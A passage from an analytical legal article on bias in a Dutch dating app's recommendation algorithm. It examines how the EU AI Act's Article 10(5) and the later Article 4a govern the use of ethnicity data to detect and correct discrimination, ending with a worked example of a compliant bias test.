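WE-Rec, a method Xia and colleagues published in 2019, treats dating as a market in which as many people as possible should find a partner. It gives priority to users with a low estimated chance of a match. Researchers have designed many other corrections for popularity bias, but mostly for recommending films or news articles, which doesn't require mutual interest.

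A cruder option is to reserve some places for profiles chosen at random. Suppose the app in the example sets aside one showing in five and divides the rest by likes, as before. The gap then levels off at 1,200 showings to 800, a ratio of 1.5. This is still unequal, but much better than in the original app, where the ratio reaches 2.6 in ten weeks and keeps rising.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not report any measurements of how the published methods affect differences between ethnic groups. They say that further research is needed to show how well the methods work for less popular users. Even a perfect correction for popularity bias would remove only the part of the discrimination that this bias causes.

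The gap also depends on the make-up of the user base, which Breeze could influence without changing its algorithm. In the example, the gap of two percentage points in the rate of likes would shrink to 0.8 points if dark-skinned users made up 40% of the app's users instead of 25%, and disappear at 50%. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze advertise more to dark-skinned people and ask them what keeps them away. For instance, Breeze at first arranged dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims who do not drink alcohol. It has since let users choose the meeting place. But recruiting more dark-skinned users won't close the gap entirely if they too prefer light-skinned partners, as the European study partly suggests.

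Breeze could therefore do a good deal to reduce a possible disadvantage, but it had no reliable way to find out whether the disadvantage existed or whether a remedy had worked. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius see some benefit in this, because companies with a fairness score may work on the score and neglect the harm it is meant to measure. That danger is real, but a company can't tell whether it has reduced the harm without a score.

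### Whether ranking by ethnicity would be unlawful

The most direct correction would be to record each user's ethnicity and move dark-skinned users up the ranking until the app shows them as often as other users. Even if Breeze could obtain the data, this might itself be discrimination. Dutch law allows preferential treatment of women and ethnic minorities only when it aims to reduce existing disadvantages and is reasonably proportionate to that aim. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. The Institute rejected this as too blunt, but accepted a later version restricted to fields where women held fewer than 35% of the posts.

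The Institute avoided this test for Breeze by treating the correction as a return to equality. Weerts and colleagues agreed with that result in a 2024 paper, *The Neutrality Fallacy*, but expected judges to treat such corrections as quotas, under the strict limits of cases such as *Marschall*. They argued that the comparison with quotas is wrong because repairing a bias in a system does not favour anyone.

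Their argument is convincing where the system created the bias. In the invented example, the app reduced the dark-skinned group to 558 showings, and raising this to 947 only undoes the amplification. Going from 947 to 1,000 is more debatable because it offsets users' own preferences, though the Institute's standard of showing everyone equally often would allow it. Above 1,000, dark-skinned users would have an advantage, and Breeze would need to meet the conditions for preferential treatment.

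A court might also object to the ranking because, like separate cut-off scores, it would make ethnicity an explicit factor in each decision, which Dutch law generally forbids, as Weerts notes. The Institute did not rely on the exception for preferential treatment, so a judge who saw the ranking as a distinction by ethnicity would need some other ground to allow it. Mutual recommendations avoid this problem because they apply the same rule to everyone.

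The missing data made this uncertainty worse, because a company that does not know how often it shows people from each group cannot demonstrate that its correction went no further than equality.

### Why a permission limited to data sets would not have been enough

Even if the high-risk list had included dating apps, Article 10(5) might not have covered Breeze's problem. Van Bekkum reads the provision as permitting the use of sensitive data only to address biases in data sets. He uses Breeze as an illustration because the Dutch app's bias may come from its user base or its algorithm. The right remedy may be an advertising campaign or a different way of showing users to each other, neither of which corrects a data set.

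In the invented example, the app's record of likes is accurate and complete, so an examiner who looked only for missing people or wrong entries would find nothing to correct. The initial difference comes from what users want and the size of each group. It then grows because of the rule that uses likes to decide which profiles to show, and this growth becomes visible only after the app has been running for some weeks.

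A provider would have had a counter-argument, because Article 10(2)(f) gives special weight to feedback loops like this one. When the app retrains its algorithm, distorted likes from earlier use become training data. The provider could then have examined those data by ethnicity and given more weight to likes for people whom the app had rarely shown. That would have been a reasonable use of the permission at each retraining. But Article 10(5) probably excluded continuous monitoring, so the provider could not have tracked the two groups' exposure from week to week, which is the easiest way to see a gap that develops in use.

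### What Breeze did after the decision

After the decision, Crul publicly invited experts to help find a solution. According to Global Dating Insights, both he and the Institute had pointed out that correcting the algorithm would require personal details about users' backgrounds. Equinet states that the developers are taking action to prevent discrimination, but does not describe what they changed.

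A year later, in September 2024, Crul gave a talk called *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* at a data science conference in Amsterdam. According to the announcement, Breeze had been consulting experts and trying to learn more through an audit that did not violate privacy law. The announcement gave no results and still said only that the recommendations "may be showing discriminatory behavior".

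When de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius published their analysis in June 2025, they still had no statistics to judge whether the app had disadvantaged anyone. They concluded that dating companies would have to use methods that need no ethnicity data. This remained the safest course until Article 4a took effect in July 2026.

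## How Article 4a extended the permission to other providers in 2026

Article 4a gives companies such as Breeze the permission they lacked under Article 10(5). It began as a minor item in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November to make the AI Act simpler and cheaper to follow. The Commission estimated that the whole package could save between €297 million and €433 million.

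The Commission's brief justification for the new article was that bias in systems outside the high-risk list can also lead to discrimination, so the organisations that develop and use those systems should be able to look for it. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and expected them not to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights. The word "technical" is less convincing for a rule that lets almost any company with an AI system hold data that the GDPR otherwise bans than it would be for a new deadline or a shorter form.

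### From "necessary" back to "strictly necessary"

The Commission also proposed relaxing Article 10(5)'s requirement that the use of sensitive data be "strictly necessary" by dropping the word "strictly", even for high-risk systems. The Commission's notes on the new article do not mention this change. Parliament and the Council later reversed it.

| Stage | Test for high-risk providers | Test for other organisations | What the written record must justify |
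| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 10(5), 2024 | Strictly necessary | No permission | Strict necessity |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Necessary | Necessary and proportionate | Necessity |
| Council draft, February 2026 | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary | Necessity |
| Final text, July 2026 | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary | Strict necessity |

It is debatable how much the missing word would have mattered. The proposal kept condition (a), so a provider would still have had to show that other data would not suffice. The Court of Justice might also have read "necessary" strictly, in line with its case law on data protection. But a provider could more easily have defended a larger sample or an extra category of data, and an authority that objected would have had to explain why it was applying a stricter test than the text required.

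The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), issued on 20 January 2026. They accepted that the high-risk list can never include every system that poses a substantial risk to people's rights. They also pointed out that a bias the developer misses may harm everyone whose data the system later processes, and even society as a whole.

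The EDPB and EDPS wanted the "strictly necessary" standard restored for everyone and the new organisations limited to looking for the kinds of bias that Article 10(2) already listed. In a press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) added that outside the high-risk list, the permission should apply only in "circumscribed situations" where the risk from the bias is serious enough. They asked the legislature to give examples of such situations, because the Commission had given none.

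The Commission's wording of paragraph 2 was also unclear. Paragraph 1 "may apply" to the new organisations, provided that "the conditions set out under the safeguards set out in this paragraph", a clause with no verb. Readers could only guess that all six conditions carried over. The EDPB and EDPS were also concerned about the word "may". They argued that if the legislature meant to give everyone a duty to look for bias, it should say so clearly.

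### What the governments wanted

On 18 February 2026, the Council circulated a revised draft that restored the strict test and rewrote paragraph 2. Comments from 21 governments appear in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

Sweden preferred the looser test, "necessary". It noted that several safeguards already protect the data, and that undetected bias may do people more harm than the processing does. This is a good argument for the permission but a weaker one for loosening it, because a developer who cannot find the bias any other way can also pass the strict test. Sweden also pointed out that the directive on police data has its own strict necessity test, so a looser test in the AI Act would have needed a rule on which prevails.

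France objected to the draft's limit on which biases count. It argued that the draft "effectively prevents proactive bias mitigation" for many applications, although looking for bias should be normal practice for every AI system. The objection seems exaggerated, because the draft covered "possible biases", so nobody would have to prove a bias before testing for it. It is also hard to think of an ethnic or religious bias worth testing for that would affect neither equal treatment nor any other fundamental right.

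Austria opposed the legal construction of Article 4a because the AI Act is a product safety law, and inspectors who enforce such laws check goods on the market. It argued that customs authorities would have to randomly check potentially all software, and that other inspectors might have to visit any company that uses AI. It wanted Article 4a to be supervised under the GDPR instead.

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union reached a deal in May 2026 on the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

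| Request | Who made it | Is it in the final text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore "strictly necessary" | EDPB and EDPS | Yes |
| Limit paragraph 2 to the biases in Article 10(2) | EDPB and EDPS | Yes |
| Require a "sufficiently serious" risk | EDPB and EDPS | Not in those words |
| Give examples from outside the high-risk list | EDPB and EDPS, Belgium, Ireland | One example, tools that assess applications for permits and licences |
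| Explain that developers should try other technical solutions first | Belgium | No, although condition (a) requires them to consider other data |
| Require deletion once the data are no longer necessary | Poland | No, although the GDPR's storage rule has a similar effect |
| Leave supervision to the GDPR system | Austria | No |

In practice, Austria may still get much of what it wanted. Article 4a is an exception to a ban in data protection law, and the EDPB and EDPS consider data protection authorities "first and foremost" competent to supervise its use.

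In the preamble to the February draft, the Council predicted that organisations outside the high-risk list would have reason to use sensitive data less often, because their systems pose lower risks. Ireland complained that this gave no real guidance and asked how such an organisation could ever show strict necessity. The final preamble omits the prediction. The omission may matter because an authority can't cite the prediction against a dating app, for example, but it doesn't prove that the legislature disagreed with the prediction.

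### Who may now test, and for which biases

Paragraph 1 of Article 4a repeats the old permission for providers of high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 extends it to providers of other AI systems and models, deployers of those systems, and deployers of high-risk systems.

Article 4a resolves most of the odd cases from the old rule. The bank that rents a mortgage model and the Dutch employer that rents a Greek recruitment system may now test those systems on their own applicants. A lender may examine its model for holiday loans as well as the one for mortgages. A developer of software that extracts information from CVs may check whether the software misreads foreign diplomas more often than domestic ones, even if it isn't classed as high-risk.

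Paragraph 2 covers the same three kinds of bias as Article 10(2), relating to health and safety, fundamental rights and unlawful discrimination. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet "all of the conditions and safeguards" in paragraph 1, so a small dating company must pseudonymise, restrict, delete and document the data just as a large bank must. The paragraph ends by stating that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias.

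The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union explain the extension in recital 9, the part of the preamble on Article 4a. They reason that deployers can cause bias by how they use a system, and that systems outside the list can also be biased. Their example of permits and licences concerns public services, and they do not mention dating apps or any other commercial service. But paragraph 2 applies to "other AI systems and models" without distinguishing between public and private ones, so this one example can hardly exclude commercial services.

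It is less clear whether a bias must also be serious. The legislature did not adopt the separate seriousness threshold that the EDPB and EDPS had proposed. Under the text, a bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination is enough. An authority could still consider seriousness when assessing strict necessity or weighing the company's interests against those of its users.

Article 4a still does not cover independent auditors and researchers. It also does not cover organisations whose software is too simple to count as an AI system, which may have been true of DUO's risk score. Such software can discriminate just as a machine learning model can, but the organisation has to look for another exception to use sensitive data to detect bias.

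Article 4a also left out high-risk systems in cars, aircraft and the other products in Section B of Annex I, which Article 10 had not covered either. A carmaker may therefore use sensitive data to test whether its voice assistant, which is not high-risk, misunderstands drivers of a particular ethnic origin, but it still has no such permission for its pedestrian detection.

The Omnibus enlarged this group by moving machinery from Section A to Section B. The manufacturer of a factory robot with a high-risk safety system could have used Article 10(5) if that paragraph had ever applied. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Its instructions refer to the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the AI Act, but Article 4a is in Chapter I. Article 10, which is in Chapter III, still refers to Article 4a, so the Commission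 might include a similar permission, but the instructions don't clearly require one.

### Whether paragraph 2 allows tests during use

Van Bekkum read Article 10(5) as allowing a provider to examine only its data sets, because the provision was linked to Article 10(2). Paragraph 1 of Article 4a keeps that link, but paragraph 2 describes the same biases directly, without mentioning Article 10 or data sets.

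For deployers, there is a strong case for reading paragraph 2 as covering more than data sets. A bank that rents a finished model usually has no access to the training data and can often examine only how the model treats its applicants. If paragraph 2 covered only data sets, the legislature would have given deployers a permission that most of them could not use. Recital 9 also refers to biases that result from deployers' actions, which arise only once somebody uses the system, and paragraph 2 gives special weight to feedback loops.

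The same recital contains an argument for a narrower reading, because the new organisations are supposed to have the permission under "the same limitations, conditions and safeguards" as in Article 10(5). If Article 10(5) was limited to data sets, that limit might carry over. The EDPB and EDPS also wanted paragraph 2 to be "similarly limited", but they were referring to the kinds of harm, not to where the developer may look for them.

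The wider reading is more persuasive, but it doesn't permit a standing register of users' ethnic origins. The word "exceptionally", the strict necessity test and the duty to delete the data after correction all count against permanent monitoring. A deployer could more easily defend a test with fixed start and end dates and a limited sample, repeated when there is a new reason to suspect bias.

If this is right, a dating company can test its app in use, while a software company that sells mortgage models may have to limit its tests to its data sets. It would be strange for the law to allow more for a dating app than for a mortgage model. A bank that builds and uses its own mortgage model is both provider and deployer, so it could rely on paragraph 2 for the tests that paragraph 1 doesn't cover. A court could remove the difference by reading paragraph 2 more narrowly or paragraph 1 more broadly,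 and the purpose of the extension favours the broader reading.

### A permission that applies before the duty

Article 4a took effect with the Omnibus on 27 July 2026. It is in Chapter I of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus sets a later start for the new bans in Chapter II but not for Article 4a. Recital 9 refers instead to the AI Act's "entry into application", for which the general date was 2 August, but the six-day difference no longer matters.

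The duties of providers of high-risk AI systems are in Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union deliberately left this gap so that providers could test while they prepare.

Article 6, which defines what counts as high-risk, is also in the postponed part, so one could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. This makes little difference to whether the developer of a mortgage model has the permission. If the model already counts as high-risk, paragraph 1 covers the developer, and if it doesn't, the model is an "other" AI system under paragraph 2. But the model's status could affect whether the developer may test beyond its data sets before December 2027.

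It is less clear whether the permission covers older systems. Under Article 111(2), operators of high-risk systems put on the market before the duties start fall under the AI Act only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this rule could remove the permission along with the duties, so a bank could not use sensitive data to test its current mortgage model for bias. The legislature can't have intended that, because it describes the rule as a "grace period" that spares older systems additional obligations, requirements and certification, and a permission is none of these.

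### The lawful basis before and after December 2027

In recital 9, the legislature repeatedly calls Article 4a a "legal basis", but cites only the GDPR's exception for sensitive data. It is therefore safer to assume that an organisation also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 GDPR. For high-risk providers, the most likely lawful basis depends on the date.

| Organisation | Most likely basis until 2 December 2027 | Most likely basis afterwards |
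| --- | --- | --- |
| Company that develops a new mortgage model | Legitimate interests | Legal obligation, as far as Article 10(2) requires the test |
| Company whose mortgage model was on the market before that date and has not changed significantly | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| Bank that rents a mortgage model | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| Dating company | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
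| Public authority that assesses permit applications | A public task, if the law gives it one that covers the test | The same |

The change affects people's right to object, which applies to processing based on legitimate interests but not to processing based on a legal obligation. If a developer tests a new mortgage model in 2027, applicants can ask it to leave out their data, and it must do so unless it has compelling grounds to refuse. In 2028 the developer could run the same test under a legal obligation, and objections could no longer distort the sample. It would still depend on applicants to state their ethnicity.

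A ban on discrimination is probably not definite enough to give a dating company a legal obligation too, because it leaves the company free to choose how to comply, including with methods that need no ethnicity data. The company might argue that it can hardly avoid discriminating without measuring, but the final sentence of paragraph 2 further weakens its case, since the legislature considered a duty to test and decided against one.

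That sentence also resolves the question the EDPB and EDPS raised about the word "may". Organisations outside the high-risk list have an exception but no duty, so each must weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses in its test, and an authority may disagree with the result.

### Article 4a applied to a dating app

Suppose a dating company suspects that its matching system shows users with a non-European background less often than others. It wants to ask a random sample of users about their ethnic origin and compare how often the system shows each group.

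| Step | The company's position | Clear or disputed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | It provides an AI system that is not high-risk. | Clear |
| Kind of bias | Unequal access to a service by ethnic origin can be unlawful discrimination. | Clear, except for how serious the bias must be |
| Strict necessity | It can't measure the gap without knowing users' origins, but it could change the algorithm without measuring. | Disputed |
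| (a) Other data | Area statistics don't fit its users, and it has no real data from which to generate synthetic records. | Fairly clear, unless a statistics office can help |
| (b) Security and pseudonymisation | It keeps coded answers on a separate server. | Clear |
| (c) Access | Two named analysts have access, and the server logs what they do. | Clear |
| (d) Other parties | It shares the answers with nobody. | Clear on its own server, disputed with a cloud host |
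| (e) Deletion | It deletes the answers after the test and any correction. | Clear for one test, disputed for an algorithm that keeps learning |
| (f) Written reasons | It records them before it asks anyone. | Clear |
| Lawful basis | It relies on legitimate interests and lets users object. | Probable, but it depends on the balance of interests |
| Test during use | It measures exposure in the running app. | Disputed, with the better arguments on the company's side |

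An authority could argue that using ethnicity data is not strictly necessary until the company has tried mutual recommendations, which reduce popularity bias without such data. The authority has a point if the company only wants to reduce a possible disadvantage. But the company may want to know whether a disadvantage exists, and changing the algorithm cannot show this. Belgium's proposal to give other technical solutions priority would have helped the authority, but the legislature did not adopt it. A cautious company would make the easy changes first and then measure any disadvantage that remains, which would also make its written reasons more convincing.

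The test involves a second kind of sensitive data, because whom users want to meet reveals their sexual orientation. A fair comparison has to allow for these preferences, since they affect how many potential partners each user has. The company can keep that information off the test server. In its ordinary database, it divides the number of times the app showed each user that week by the average for users with the same gender and preferences, and copies only the result to the test server. A user shown 8 times in a group that averages 10 gets a score of 0.8, and the analysts never see which group it was. For very small groups, the company would also have to check that the score alone does not reveal the group.

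These scores also allow the company to work out how many users it needs. Suppose a quarter of its users have a non-European background and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.6. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the sample must contain about

N = 2.8² × 0.6² × (1/0.75 + 1/0.25) ÷ d²

users. For a gap of 0.2, such as average scores of 1.05 and 0.85, this gives about 380 people. For a gap of 0.1 it gives about 1,500. If only half the users answer, the company has to ask twice as many. It would be difficult to argue that a company with 30,000 users needs to know the origins of all of them.

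If a company collects the data by asking users, relying on Article 4a differs less in practice from relying on consent than it first appears, because users can still decline to answer. Missing answers therefore remain a statistical problem. The company mainly gains legal certainty, since the test no longer fails if an authority finds that the users' consent was invalid.

The company could avoid that problem by guessing everyone's origins from names or profile texts. Article 4a lifts the ban on sensitive data for inferred labels as well as stated ones, if the company meets the conditions. But the company would be labelling thousands of people who never answered a question about their ethnicity, and it would have to tell them about the labelling. Some of the labels would be wrong. An authority could well decide that users' interests outweigh the company's.

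If the company finds a gap, it can use the same sample to compare corrections. For two weeks it might give half of its users mutual recommendations and leave the rest on the old algorithm, then check which half has the smaller gap. Each user's exposure depends on other users, so dividing them by city would work better than dividing them at random. The company can then adopt the better version and delete the answers. It can't use Article 4a to keep a record of everyone's ethnicity and permanently move some groups up the ranking.

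The gap may return if the algorithm keeps learning, so the company could repeat the test with a new sample, for example every six months. With 380 answers each time, it would collect data on about 760 of the 30,000 users each year, or 2.5%. Each round needs its own justification, and an authority might object that a fixed schedule amounts to monitoring. The company has a stronger case if an event prompts the new test, such as a major change to the algorithm or a run of complaints.

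### The separate proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission proposed a broader Digital Omnibus on the same day as the AI Omnibus. It would amend the GDPR, and the draft would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems and models. This exception serves a different purpose from Article 4a, although it is easy to mistake for a wider version of it.

The proposed exception concerns sensitive data that end up in an AI system by accident, for example when a developer trains a language model on millions of web pages, some of which mention people's illnesses. The developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it finds. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to prevent the data from appearing in the system's outputs or reaching others. A dating company that asks its users about their ethnic origin collects sensitive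 data on purpose, so this exception would not cover its test.

The GDPR amendment is still a proposal, and the AI Omnibus became law without changing the text of Article 9 GDPR. If the EU adopts the amendment, courts will have to decide how the two exceptions apply when a developer accidentally finds ethnicity data in its training material and then wants to use it to look for bias. In early 2026, Germany was still examining how Article 4a interacts with other legal bases for training AI on personal data.

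### Guidance on Article 4a

Companies that want to use Article 4a have little official guidance. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS expected the joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act to appear later that year. The Commission also plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. These could cover Article 4a(1), because Article 10 refers to it, but the Commission has less reason to discuss Article 4a(2) there. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted either paragraph.

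During the negotiations, Portugal asked whether the Commission would publish common criteria for strict necessity and explain how companies can prove to an authority that their safeguards are adequate. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union did not require the Commission to do either. That omission is an inconvenience for a large bank with its own lawyers, but a small dating company may decide that a voluntary test is not worth the risk of a fine under the GDPR.
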